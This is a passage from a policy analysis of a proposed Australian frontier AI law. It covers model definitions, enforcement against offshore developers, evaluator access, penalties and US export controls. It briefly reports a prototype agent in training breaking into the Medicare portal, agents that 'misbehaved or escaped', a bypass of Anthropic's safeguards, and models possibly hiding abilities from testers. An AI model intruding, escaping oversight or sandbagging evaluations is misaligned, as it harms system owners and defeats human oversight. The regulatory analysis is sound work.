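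Australian ministers have similar powers in other fields. Under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, the Home Affairs Minister can declare a port, power station or other critical asset a "system of national significance", which can bring extra cyber security duties. The minister must first tell the operator, give reasons and normally allow 28 days for a reply. These declarations are private to avoid giving attackers a list of targets. Secrecy is less necessary in a frontier AI law because the large AI companies are already well known. Publishing the names would also let outsiders check whether the regulator treated similar companies alike.

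A power to designate can influence companies without being used, but it loses force once a company doubts that the minister will act. This happened with the News Media Bargaining Code of 2021, which lets the Treasurer designate a digital platform that must then negotiate payments with news publishers. No Treasurer designated a platform in the Code's first four years. Google and Meta made deals with publishers anyway, so for a while the threat of designation seemed to be enough. In March 2024 Meta said it would not renew its deals. The Government still did not designate the company, and nine months later it announced the News Bargaining Incentive instead.

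Frontier developers might have similar doubts. The Government wants them to invest in Australian data centres, so a minister could hesitate to designate a company that was about to announce one. A minister might also designate a company because of a public quarrel, but overlook a competitor with an equally dangerous model that had stayed out of the news. Giving the decision to the new regulator, with advice from the AI Safety Institute, would be safer.

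The usual safeguards for official designation are published criteria, notice with reasons, a chance to reply, and review. The Administrative Review Tribunal can usually replace a decision with its own if Parliament gives it jurisdiction, whereas the Federal Court mainly checks whether a decision was lawful. These steps take time, but thousands of people can download an open-weight model on the day it is released. Parliament could let the regulator designate a model immediately for, say, 60 days while the developer prepares its reply. If designation brought only testing, security and reporting duties at first, a mistaken designation would do the developer little harm.

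Official designation doesn't help with a model the regulator has never heard of. OpenAI had not released the prototype that entered the Medicare portal, and nobody in Canberra could have designated it in June. The regulator would need some way to learn about large training runs before it could decide which models to designate.

### The first large model built with a new technique

Simplythought suggested another trigger, which would apply before training. For example, if a model with 70 billion parameters and a new architecture performed as well as the frontier models, the next significantly larger model with that architecture would count as high-risk under the law. The smaller model would have shown that the architecture works, but nobody would yet know what it could produce at a larger scale.

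This would cover models that a compute threshold misses. If the small model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, the usual formula puts its training compute at about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A successor trained on the same number of tokens could have 110 billion parameters and stay just under the EU's threshold of 10^25, or 1.1 trillion and stay just under California's threshold of 10^26. OpenAI's reasoning models are a possible past example, because OpenAI built later versions by applying more computing power to a training method that had already produced a large improvement.

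It is hard to decide what counts as a new technique, because developers change something in almost every training run and keep the important changes secret. It is also unclear whether "first" means first in the world or first for that developer. If it means first in the world, a company that copied the method a month later would not be covered, even if it had much weaker safeguards.

A measurable version would be based on the improvement instead of the method. The law could require a developer to notify the regulator if its small model matched a model on a published list using less than a tenth of the compute, and the developer planned to train a larger one in the same way. The factor of ten is arbitrary, but if the regulator published a compute figure for each listed model, the developer could check from its own records whether it met the threshold before starting the larger run.

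### Five cases under four tests

The cases in the table are invented. The compute threshold is 10^25 FLOP and the revenue threshold is US$500 million in worldwide sales, with no other condition. A model meets the capability test if it carries out a complete intrusion into a simulated network without human help. Under designation, the regulator may name any developer whose model appears similarly dangerous.

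| Case | Compute | Revenue | Capability | Designation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large US laboratory trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and earns US$20 billion a year. The model passes the test. | Covered | Covered | Covered | Possible, but hardly needed |
| A rich new laboratory with no revenue uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Its unreleased model would pass. | Covered | Not covered | Covered once somebody tests it | Possible if the regulator knows about the model |
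| An overseas open-weight laboratory uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP and earns US$80 million. Its model passes. | Not covered | Not covered | Covered once somebody tests it | Possible, but probably after release |
| An Australian start-up earns A$4 million. It spends 10^22 FLOP adapting another company's model, which took 2 × 10^25, for accountants. The result fails. | Covered only if the original training counts | Not covered | Not covered | No good reason |
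| A bank with A$25 billion in revenue uses a small credit model that cannot hack anything. | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | No good reason |

The capability test seems to get all five right, but that is partly because the table uses assumed test results. A real regulator would have to obtain each model and test it properly. This would be easiest for the open-weight model because anyone can download it, but the developer cannot take it back once it is released. The new laboratory could still fix or delete its model, but outsiders cannot test it without permission.

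The revenue test performs worst because it covers the bank, whose credit model a frontier regulator has no reason to oversee, and misses two developers with dangerous models.

Whether the start-up is covered depends on how the law counts compute. If the law counted all the compute behind the start-up's model, as California's Act does on one reading, the start-up would take on frontier duties for adding about 0.05 per cent to another company's training compute. Counting only the start-up's own training compute would avoid this.

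### A two-stage definition

The tests work better in sequence, with compute as the first filter that Heim and Koessler proposed. New techniques and designation can add models that compute misses, and capability can then decide how strict the duties should be. An Australian definition could work like this:

1. A general-purpose model enters the first stage if its developer expects to use more than 10^25 FLOP to train it, plans to scale up an unusually efficient technique, or receives a designation. The developer must notify the regulator, secure and monitor the model during training, report serious incidents, and allow testing.
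2. The model enters the second stage if tests show that it can do something on a published list of dangers, or leave serious doubt. The developer must then meet the full duties, including a published safety framework, continuing independent evaluation and safeguards that suit the danger.

A model would stay in the second stage until the regulator decided, with reasons, that its abilities no longer posed a serious danger, even if better models had since arrived. The first stage would have to include prototypes and models under internal testing, because the Medicare intrusion came from such a model. Revenue could still determine who pays for the more expensive audits.

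Under this definition, the large US laboratory and the rich new one would have duties before training began, and their models would enter the second stage after testing. The definition would not cover the bank or the accountants' start-up.

The open-weight laboratory is still a problem because its model is below the compute threshold. Unless the developer disclosed that it had used an unusually efficient technique, the regulator might not learn of the model until its public release. The regulator could then designate the developer and require earlier notice of its next model, but people would keep their copies of this one. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^24 would cover the laboratory before release, but the regulator would have to supervise many more developers, most of them harmless.

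The definition would also miss a start-up that spends a few thousand dollars removing the safeguards from an open-weight model and sells the result to criminals. Its training is far too small for the first stage. The regulator could designate the modified model, but somebody else could repeat the work in a week. Criminal law is a better tool, because the seller intends the harm or at least knows about it. The definition also leaves out firms that combine ordinary models in a very good harness. Parliament could let the regulator designate whole systems as well as models, but a law meant for developers would then cover some deployers.

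The first stage would also wrongly cover some harmless models. A company that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that was good at translation and little else would have to notify the regulator and pay for testing. The regulator could relax the first-stage duties for a model that passed its tests, but that would be risky if the model had hidden its abilities, so the duty to report serious incidents should continue.

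## Enforcing the rules against offshore developers

Most frontier developers are offshore developers, with their staff, models and training computers mainly outside Australia. Even a statute that defines frontier models well may have little effect on them. Parliament therefore has to consider whether an Australian statute can apply to a foreign company, whether a regulator can obtain the facts, and whether anyone can collect a penalty. Australian courts and tribunals have mostly found that a statute can apply. Obtaining the facts and collecting a penalty are harder, and a regulator may establish that the statute applies but do neither.

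### Whether an Australian statute can apply

The Constitution doesn't mention AI. The Global Legal Post suggests that Parliament might rely on its power over postal, telegraphic, telephonic "and other like services", which would suit models that customers use over the internet. Parliament's power over foreign corporations seems a more direct basis, since nearly all overseas frontier developers are companies. The High Court has also read the external affairs power as covering matters physically outside Australia. Parliament would still have to state in the Act that it applies overseas, because courts normally presume that an Act deals with people and events in Australia.

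Many federal laws apply to a foreign company if it carries on business in Australia. The best-known decision on that phrase in the internet age concerns Valve, an American company that sells video games through its online store, Steam. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Valve for misleading customers about their refund rights. Valve had no Australian office, and its contracts chose the law of Washington State. In 2016 the Federal Court held that Australian consumer law applied anyway. Valve had about 2.2 million Australian accounts, earned regular revenue from them, owned servers in Australia and paid local companies for space and power. The court imposed a penalty of A$3 million, and Valve lost its appeal in 2017.

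A developer that sells subscriptions to Australians is in much the same position as Valve, and a clause in its terms of service will not exempt it from Australian law. The comparison is weaker if the developer runs everything from data centres overseas, because the court relied partly on Valve's servers in Australia. A frontier Act could remove the doubt by covering anyone who supplies a model to customers in Australia.

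After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a quiz app exposed users' personal data, Facebook's American parent company argued that it did no business in Australia because Australian users had contracts with Facebook Ireland. In 2022 the full Federal Court disagreed, at least for the purpose of letting the privacy commissioner serve court papers overseas. The parent had placed cookies (small tracking files) on Australian devices and provided an interface that Australian app makers used. No court made a final ruling on the point, because the company, by then called Meta, settled in December 2024 and agreed to a A$50 million payment scheme. A developer that signed its Australian contracts through one company and kept its models in another would therefore be taking a risk if it assumed that Australian law could not reach the second. The case also took almost five years, long enough for developers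 to release several generations of frontier models.

Clearview AI copied billions of images of faces from the internet and sold a search tool to police. In 2021 the privacy commissioner found its practices unreasonably intrusive and unfair, and ordered it to stop collecting Australians' images and destroy the ones it had. Clearview replied that it no longer had Australian customers. In 2023 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal held that it was still carrying on business in Australia, because its software systematically collected images from servers there and its product depended on them. This is probably the most useful decision for enforcing rules on unreleased models, which have no customers but may be trained on a lot of data from Australian websites. However, courts don't have to follow a tribunal's reasoning.

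Clearview dropped its challenge later in 2023, which left the order in force. A year later the commissioner announced that she would take no further action, although there was no public evidence that the company had complied.

In 2024 the eSafety Commissioner, who enforces online safety law, met a different limit when she ordered X Corp to remove posts showing the stabbing of a bishop in a Sydney church. X blocked the posts for users in Australia, but anyone there with a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises a user's location, could still see them. The Federal Court refused to extend a temporary order hiding the posts worldwide. The statute required X to take "all reasonable steps", and the judge did not think it reasonable for an Australian official to decide what people in other countries could see. The court also had expert evidence that an American court would be highly unlikely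 to enforce such an order.

A frontier regulator could therefore probably order a developer to stop supplying a model to Australians. An order to halt a training run in Texas, or to withdraw a model everywhere, would face the same objections. Parliament could overcome the first objection by granting the power in very clear words, but it can't make an American court cooperate.

X lost a separate case about a penalty. In February 2023 the Commissioner asked Twitter Inc how it dealt with child sexual exploitation material, and in October she issued an infringement notice for A$610,500 over its response. Twitter had by then merged into X Corp, which argued that the duty to answer had ended with the old company. The Federal Court rejected this argument in 2024, and X lost an appeal in 2025. A developer probably can't avoid a reporting duty by merging or reorganising. But the result depended partly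 on Nevada's merger law, so an Australian Act should state expressly that duties pass to a successor.

### What it means to operate in Australia

The ministers said that the new protections would apply to "all frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia", according to iTnews. This would be an odd legal test because a regulator would have to prove that a company wished to operate in the country. A test that covered companies operating in Australia, whatever they wished, would still work well in some situations and badly in others.

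A test of whether a developer operates in Australia works best when the developer sells its model here. A company with paying customers in Sydney operates in Australia on any ordinary reading, and Valve's case supports this. The doubtful cases involve an intermediary. If an Australian bank rents an American model through a cloud company, for example, the developer may have no contract with anyone in Australia. To address this, the Act could cover a developer that makes its model available here "directly or through another person".

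The second situation is an unreleased model that reaches Australian systems during training, as OpenAI's agent did in June 2026. OpenAI already operates in Australia because it sells ChatGPT here, so the duties would cover the prototype if they applied to the whole company and to every stage of development. But a laboratory with no Australian customers could train the same agent, and that agent could break into the same portal. It would be hard to say that this laboratory wished to operate here. Clearview's case might help, although an agent that visits a few government websites for research is quite different from a company whose product consists of what it collects.

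The Joint Select Committee's October letter has a similar problem. According to UA.News, the committee wanted incident reporting from developers "deploying models and autonomous agents in Australia". The June agent was still in training, so on a strict reading nobody had deployed it. The reporting duty would still apply if it covered everything done by a company that deploys another model in Australia, but the bill would need to make that explicit.

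Criminal law takes a better approach. The Criminal Code's computer offences can apply to conduct overseas if its result occurs in Australia. Parliament could similarly require any frontier developer, whether or not it does business in Australia, to report when its model enters a computer here without permission. Imposing all six duties on that basis would be excessive, since almost any agent with internet access will eventually open an Australian web page.

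The third and hardest situation is when an overseas laboratory publishes a frontier model's weights, meaning its trained parameters, on a website where people in Australia can download them. The laboratory may have no Australian revenue, contracts or servers. Parliament could define publishing to Australians as operating in Australia, but the law would then apply to a company that has nothing to lose by ignoring it. An order to take the model down worldwide would raise the problem in the X case, and blocking the download page in Australia would only inconvenience people without a VPN. Copies already downloaded would remain in either case. British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee gave this issue its own heading, "Stronger safeguards for irreversible release", in their November report.

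How much this matters depends partly on how far open-weight models trail the leading models. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated an average lag of about three months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute's trends report that December gave a range of four to eight months. On those figures, if a closed model gained a dangerous ability in January, people could probably download a comparable model between April and September. An Australian duty on the closed model's developer would give defenders a few months to repair their systems, which is useful but temporary.

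Both estimates predate Claude Mythos, and the gap in hacking may be wider than the general average. Abigail Bradshaw, the head of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), told the parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were "several leagues ahead" of their competitors, Information Age reported. That is hard to reconcile with a gap of three months, or with ASD's warning in April that nobody should assume attackers will be many months behind. Bradshaw may have meant whole systems, whereas the April warning was partly about techniques for finding software flaws. She was also arguing for closer ties with the two companies.

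Piper Alderman notes that the Joint Select Committee wants the Government to support Australians who adapt open-weight models, because foreign governments and suppliers can cut off access to closed ones. A rule that kept open weights out of Australia would conflict with that goal.

### Getting the facts from overseas

Australian agencies now depend mostly on what developers choose to tell them. Bradshaw said ASD was "learning largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations" about agents that misbehaved or escaped. A reporting duty would help, but a regulator also needs a way to check that reports are complete, and the records are usually on the developer's computers overseas.

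The committee's main answer is to embed evaluators with "employee-like access", who would report safety findings and incidents to the Government. This access could mean a staff account, a seat in safety meetings and permission to search training records. An evaluator with that access might have learned of the Medicare intrusion as soon as OpenAI documented it, and could have told Canberra almost a month before the company did. Nobody at OpenAI had noticed the intrusion before the company documented it, so an evaluator would have had to search the records independently to find it sooner.

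An Australian official has no power to enter an American laboratory, so the evaluator would need the company's agreement. The company would presumably agree because refusing would put its Australian business at risk. But an evaluator who can see everything an employee sees could take trade secrets to a competitor, so the company would want a binding promise of secrecy, with an exception for reports to the regulator.

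It would also be impractical for every country to send its own evaluator to every laboratory. If countries worked through the network of safety institutes, as the committee suggested, one well-placed team could serve several governments, and a developer would not have to answer the same questions for each of them. The arrangement would do little about Chinese developers, because China was not among the network's founding members.

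Britain is the obvious partner. Its institute had tested more than 30 frontier models by January 2026, according to a House of Lords debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026). The two countries' institutes signed a memorandum of understanding on 25 May. According to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, they will share information about frontier capabilities, research findings and good practice in evaluation, and may exchange staff. The announcement does not mention a right for Australia to request a test or see a developer's confidential results. A developer that gives the British institute confidential access may well object to it sharing the results with Australia.

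The British institute also lacks the legal power that Australia would hope to rely on, because no statute guarantees it access to models. If a developer refused access, the institute would have no more legal authority over the company than a customer does. An Australian statute might even help the institute by making cooperation with it a condition of selling models in Australia.

The Australian AI Safety Institute is small. Its four-year budget, at roughly two dollars to the pound, is about the same as the £15 million the UK Government set aside for a single programme of research grants on keeping advanced AI under control. The institute has recruited some experienced people, though. Helen Wilson, a deputy secretary of the industry department, told the inquiry that it had hired Australians from Silicon Valley. A few such people could review British tests and ask good questions, but they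 could not work as evaluators in several laboratories and also test models in Australia.

To make the regulator's job easier, Parliament could require offshore developers to appoint a local representative who holds the main safety documents and accepts legal notices, as the European Union's AI Act does for many foreign developers. It could also let the regulator presume that a model is high-risk if its developer refuses access. Under a two-stage definition, for example, a model that nobody could test would move straight to the stricter stage. This would give developers a reason to provide evidence that the regulator could not seize.

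### Protecting the contents of a report

The committee wants limited-use protections for frontier developers to encourage early reports. For some cyber incidents, Australia already has such rules, restricting what the authorities can do with information a victim gives them. According to Piper Alderman's summary, the committee's October letter dealt with information that companies disclosed voluntarily. The final report extends the protection to information that companies must provide, which makes more sense if reporting is going to be compulsory.

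If a developer reports that its agent broke into a hospital's booking system, limited-use protection would stop a regulator from using the report to fine the developer, but the regulator could still bring a case based on the hospital's server logs. It could also search a local developer's premises or question its staff. If the developer is offshore, the regulator may have little evidence besides the logs, which would show the break-in but not whether the developer ignored earlier warnings. The protection could then give the developer something close to immunity.

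To reduce the problem, the protection should probably exclude reports that are late or leave out important facts. Independent evaluators could also give the regulator separate evidence, as long as the company could not protect everything they saw by mentioning it in a report first.

There is some reason to expect the largest companies to cooperate. OpenAI said it would work with the Government on the legislation (So, 2026, *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*). But the offer followed a public embarrassment and doesn't commit any other developer.

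### Penalties and other ways to apply pressure

Fines are only one way to influence a foreign company. The table gives a rough judgement of which measures would work on different developers, including those with no offices, equipment, bank deposits or other assets in Australia.

| Measure | Developer with Australian customers and assets | Developer with Australian customers but no assets | Developer with neither |
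|---|---|---|---|
| Fines | Yes | Partly, through money that customers here owe it | Rarely |
| "Failure to prevent" offence | Yes | Mainly as a threat to its reputation | Very little |
| Government purchasing | Yes, if it wants government work | Yes, if it wants government work | No |
| Duties on local cloud providers and deployers | Yes | Yes | Only where they host or use its open weights |
| Conditions on training in Australia | Yes, if it trains here | No | No |

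The November plan relies on "significant penalties", but foreign courts generally do not collect another country's fines. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, excludes fines and penalties from its law on recognising foreign money judgments. Even if a developer has no other assets in Australia, a court here may be able to reach money that its customers owe it. If an Australian bank owes the developer A$5 million for using a model, a court could usually order the bank to pay the Government instead. This would not work if an overseas cloud company collected the money, or if the customers were thousands of people paying A$30 a month by credit card. Personal penalties for directors would also be hard to enforce, because most of the relevant directors live abroad.

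Australian rules may be easier to enforce against OpenAI than against most offshore developers. The Straits Times reports that the company is involved in building a large data centre on the outskirts of Sydney. OpenAI may not own the site, however, and if it is only a tenant, it may own little that a court could seize.

Mayger reported that the Rapid Review suggested criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance", in addition to the "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop a model from doing harm. The non-compliance offence would be easier to prove because it would rest on a breach of a stated duty, so a court would not have to decide what steps were reasonable during a training run.

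Australia has had an offence of failing to prevent foreign bribery since September 2024. A company has a defence if it shows that it had adequate procedures. If the AI offence followed the same pattern, the developer would have to produce evidence of its precautions, which would help when records are kept overseas. But the Rapid Review's wording seems to make the lack of reasonable steps part of the offence, in which case prosecutors would normally have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt. They could ask American authorities for help in getting evidence, but those authorities may be slow or unwilling, particularly if the conduct is not a crime in the United States. That could also prevent the extradition of an executive.

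The June intrusion also might not have met the test, because it did so little direct harm. The Australian Federal Police said there was "no identified need for further law enforcement action at this stage". A new offence would make little difference if nobody reported or investigated the crime.

Government purchasing avoids most of these difficulties. The Commonwealth can refuse to buy from a developer that has not met the duties, and its contracts can require prompt notice of incidents. It doesn't need to collect anything from overseas, and it could start before the bill passes. But the Government badly wants access to frontier models, which Bradshaw called "a matter of urgency". OpenAI already gives Australian cyber defenders advanced tools through a Trusted Access for Cyber partnership, according to the Australian Signals Directorate. If only two companies are far ahead, refusing to buy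 from one would hurt the Government too, so a threat to give a large contract to the other might be more believable.

Duties on local businesses look like the strongest measure against a developer that has customers in Australia but no assets here. Consumer law already does this by treating an importer as the manufacturer if the real manufacturer has no place of business in Australia. A frontier Act could bar cloud companies from offering a frontier model here unless its developer was on a register of those meeting the Act's duties. It could also require banks and other large deployers to check the register. The regulator could inspect and fine these local companies, and a developer that stayed off the register would lose sales, though it might decide to leave the Australian market.

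If developers had to meet the duties for all of their models to stay on the register, it would also give the regulator some influence over unreleased models. It would not affect a laboratory that sells nothing in Australia. The costs would fall on Australian businesses, so checking the register should be as simple as looking up a name, and small deployers, such as a plumber who uses a chatbot for invoices, should probably be exempt.

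### Bringing the training to Australia

Several officials would prefer to address the problem by having developers do more of their work in Australia. Cameron Gifford, a deputy secretary in the Prime Minister's department, told the inquiry that the Government wanted "access and influence" with companies that train models in Australia, and that this would make discussions with law enforcement much easier. Anna-Maria Arabia, the chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, went further and argued that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain.

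Arabia's "only" seems too strong, because a register enforced through cloud companies would work even if no models were trained in Australia. But local training would clearly help. A company with thousands of chips in a New South Wales data centre plainly operates in Australia, has staff a regulator can question, and can't easily move its project.

The main condition would be early access for ASD, as the committee proposed. Bradshaw suggested that the Government could compel this access so her agency could test the newest models and propose safety improvements. ASD says it already has the most advanced models available, but the access depends on a digital connection with the United States. Early access would give it more time before release, and it would gain resilience if the models also ran in Australia. The law should state how far ahead of release access must begin, since a company could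 otherwise comply by providing it the night before.

Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute* reports that the committee also wants to reserve some computing capacity for domestic use. Its proposed licences for large data centres could also put pressure on offshore developers if they required operators to accept only tenants that met the frontier duties. The committee has not settled who would need a licence or who would issue it.

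These conditions bind only companies that choose to come to Australia, and only for as long as they want to stay. Officials told the inquiry that Australia had no locally trained cutting-edge models, and that copyright law was the companies' main concern. The Government may therefore have to offer copyright concessions to attract developers before it can impose conditions on them, and many creators oppose such concessions. A developer could also train a modest model in Australia and keep its most powerful one in the United States. If early access applied only to models trained here, ASD might get to examine only the less worrying model.

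## What Australia gains and risks by making its own frontier rules

Even a frontier law that Australia can enforce might add little, because the leading developers already have similar duties in the European Union and several American states. It could also give them a reason to offer Australians less.

When Albanese announced the duties, he called Australia "a first mover in this space", The Straits Times reported, but Europe's rules for the most capable models began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. The claim is more accurate when Australia is compared with the US federal government. According to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic Tell Australia They Would Welcome Data Breach Rules* (2026), a bill before Congress in October would make AI companies report dangerous behaviour, but no general duty was in force.

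### What the six duties would add

The table compares the six duties, and the penalties for breaching them, with those in three foreign laws. Europe's code of practice is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Most leading developers signed at least its safety chapter, though Meta refused. The American columns show the duties of the largest developers.

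| Australian proposal | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | What would be new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security controls in development and deployment | Protect the model and the computers it runs on | Publish and follow measures to protect unreleased parameters | As in California | Little, unless Australia prescribes controls for models in training |
| Identify and manage serious risks | Assess and reduce "systemic" risks | Publish and follow a method for catastrophic risks | As in California | Little |
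| Allow independent evaluation | Outside evaluators in most cases, and the Commission can test models itself | No duty, but developers must disclose their use of outside assessors | Independent audit every year | Evaluation by or for Australia |
| Notify incidents rapidly | Tell the Commission within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Tell the state within 15 days, or an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Notice to the Australian Government |
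| Maintain and publish a safety framework | Send it to the Commission, and publish a summary if necessary | Publish it | Publish it | Almost nothing |
| Respond to updated standards | The Commission can revise thresholds and guidance | Review the framework every year | As in California | Standards that Australian officials can update |
| Significant penalties | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to US$1 million per violation | Up to US$3 million for repeat violations | Penalties under Australian law |

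Much of the paperwork for the Australian publication duty already exists. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the European term "systemic risk" and the Californian term "critical safety incident", and covers security, model reporting and outside experts. A company with such a document could probably meet the Australian duty by adding a few pages.

The duty to notify the Australian Government would add the most. OpenAI had documented the Medicare intrusion by 12 August 2026. Europe's code gives signatories five days to report a serious cyber security breach, so if this one counted as serious, officials in Brussels might have heard about it by 17 August. California's definition of a reportable incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and probably would not have covered this intrusion. An Australian deadline would have required OpenAI to tell the Australian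 Government, which neither the European nor the Californian rules would have done.

Australian evaluation would add less if it repeated other countries' tests. In *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a report for the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney, Merchant (2026) puts the UK AI Security Institute's budget at about A$132 million a year, roughly 18 times that of its Australian counterpart. Merchant wants the Australian institute to work only on national security evaluations, drawing on intelligence about what adversaries can do. That would suit a frontier law aimed at cyber attacks and weapons, but it would leave the institute little time to evaluate hiring software.

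Australian penalties probably wouldn't change how a large developer trains its models. A company with US$20 billion in annual revenue already faces a possible European fine of US$600 million. But European fines don't cover a failure to warn Australia, so the notification duty needs its own penalty.

### The loss of access in June 2026

Around 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with the restricted Mythos 5 but diverts dangerous questions to weaker models. On 12 June the US Government ordered Anthropic to keep both models from foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Information Age's *Australia regains Anthropic's Fable AI* reports Anthropic's account that the order came after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic then switched off both models for all customers, including Americans, according to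 MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*.

Some American operators of critical infrastructure got Mythos 5 back in late June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June and Fable returned the next day, so ordinary Australian users lost it for about 19 days. Australian security agencies fared worse. The United States Studies Centre noted in a separate article that they had waited two months for the preview version of Mythos. The ban came two weeks after they got it. They still had no access in early July, but had probably regained it by October, when ASD said it had the most advanced models available.

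American policy caused the loss of access. Australia had no frontier AI law in June, and ministers had not yet proposed one. Not regulating AI companies did not protect Australian access then and would not prevent another ban. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US Government's request, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026).

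Merchant argues that this dependence is structural. Only the United States and China develop frontier models, and security concerns rule out Chinese ones for Australia's most important uses. Building data centres in Australia doesn't end the dependence, because American companies own most of the computing equipment and the US Government might be able to direct them. Amazon's cloud business, for instance, will run the A$2 billion platform for Australia's top secret data. Merchant also thinks that an Australian model costing A$5 billion would be well behind the frontier.

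The Department of Defence has similar worries. Its chief AI officer, Chris Crozier, told the inquiry that Defence could not use offshore technology where "someone can have a bad day and turn it off", Information Age reported.

Merchant proposes making this dependence safer through written commitments. Australia would seek an exemption from US export controls on frontier models, like the one it already has for much defence trade under AUKUS, its security pact with Britain and the United States. It would also seek agreements with the laboratories on access and timing, and use the Australian AI Standards to make new data centres conditional on guaranteed computing capacity for sensitive Australian work. In return, it could offer processed minerals, national security evaluations and sites for training models. Merchant accepts that such commitments last only while the United States has an interest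 in keeping them.

This plan could conflict with a strong regulator. Merchant writes that the US Government must trust Australia not to use its jurisdiction against American interests before American companies train frontier models in Australia. Giving an Australian official the power to stop a training run in New South Wales would strain that trust. The six duties do not include such a power, but Parliament would have to consider the effect on access if it added one.

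### Whether rules delay products or drive them away

Europe provides most of the evidence that regulation keeps AI products out of a market.

| Product | What the company did | Reason | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI blocked it in Italy on 31 March 2023 | An order from the Italian privacy regulator | It returned after four weeks, with new privacy notices and age checks |
| Google's Bard chatbot | Google postponed its EU launch in June 2023 | Questions from the Irish privacy regulator | It launched in July, about four months after the United States and Britain |
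| Meta AI assistant | Meta paused its EU launch in June 2024 | The Irish regulator's concerns about training on users' posts | It arrived in March 2025 with fewer features |
| Apple Intelligence | Apple left it off EU iPhones in 2024 | EU competition rules | It arrived in March 2025, five months after the United States |
| Llama 3.2 image models | Meta's licence excluded EU-based developers from September 2024 | "Unpredictable" European regulation, in Meta's account | Meta excluded them from Llama 4 as well |

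Privacy and competition law caused most of these delays. Such laws can force a company to redesign a product for one region. But a developer required to test a model for dangerous abilities can run the tests once and release the same model everywhere. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in Europe at the same time as in its other markets in August 2025, days after the EU's frontier duties began. That is only one launch, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone under those rules.

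A frontier law would be more likely to delay launches if an Australian evaluation had to finish before each release. The institute's present budget could easily lead to a queue. OpenAI's proposal for American federal law would avoid this delay, according to a critique by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American policy group. The US Government's testing centre would evaluate each model before release, but it could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. This would protect the launch date, but the evaluation duty would achieve almost nothing if the centre were slow. The Australian announcement says that companies must allow evaluation, but it does not say when.

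Australia has also had a company withdraw part of its service. On 18 February 2021 Facebook, now Meta, stopped Australians from seeing or sharing news on its platform because of the planned News Media Bargaining Code. It also blocked pages belonging to health departments, charities and emergency services. Five days later the Government agreed to amendments, including a month's notice before a platform could be designated under the Code. Parliament passed the amended Code on 25 February, and news started to return the next day. In August 2023 Meta blocked news in Canada over a similar law, and the block was still in place two years later.

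Facebook could drop news when the Code threatened to make it pay for it, because news was a small part of its service. A frontier developer that wanted to avoid the Australian duties altogether might have to withdraw all its models from Australia. It could more easily keep selling older models and delay the newest one. Outsiders would find it hard to prove that the duties caused the delay, because developers already release their most capable models to selected customers first.

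OpenAI and Anthropic also have reasons to stay. Reuters reported that each had agreed to be the main buyer of computing power from large data centres that developers plan to build in Australia, and that both were waiting for clearance. Duties costing a few million dollars a year would probably not outweigh such projects, although a company could use the projects to bargain for weaker duties.

### What the companies and the US Government have said

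OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly accepted one part of the plan, a legal duty to disclose breaches. OpenAI's Jason Kwon told the inquiry on 6 October that, after finding the intrusions, the company had been trying to invent a standard for disclosing them. "That is a function that a legal measure can provide," he said. David Masters, Anthropic's head of policy for Australia and New Zealand, said his company would be open to a law requiring AI companies to disclose breaches. But both men spoke five weeks before ministers announced the six duties, so their remarks don't show whether the companies accept independent evaluation or large penalties.

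In its submission to the inquiry, OpenAI called "policy certainty" critical to decisions about where to train models, Information Age reported. The quoted passages are about copyright and investment, not safety duties.

The companies have taken more detailed positions overseas. In September OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory "capability-based" national rules, including testing standards, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* observed that a well-funded laboratory already does everything on OpenAI's list, so the rules would require little extra work from OpenAI. Anthropic has proposed making it illegal for a laboratory to lie about whether it follows its own safety framework. Australia could add that rule with little effort, and it would strengthen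 the duty to publish a framework.

As of 4 December, neither the US Government nor the Tech Council of Australia, the main lobby group for technology companies, appears to have taken a public position on the six duties. The US Government would find it awkward to object to evaluation or reporting in principle, because it already receives some of what Australia wants. When it lifted the June ban, Anthropic agreed to work with it on future releases and to report malicious activity. It could still object to a foreign government having similar access.

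A frontier law could also bring trade pressure from the United States. In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations, in his view, discriminated against American companies. He was not talking about AI safety, but Merchant notes that the United States made its technology deal with Britain depend on unrelated trade issues and later suspended the deal. Merchant advises Australia to insist that its own deal be kept separate from such issues. A frontier law would be easier to defend if it applied equally to American, Chinese and Australian developers.

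### Copying, recognising or replacing foreign rules

Parliament could copy a foreign threshold, accept compliance with foreign law as sufficient, or set an Australian line.

| Design | Cost to developers | Legal certainty | If the foreign rule is later weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a foreign threshold | Low for working out who must comply, but the Australian duties still cost something | High, as long as Australia also copies the definitions | Australia keeps the old threshold, unless its Act follows foreign changes |
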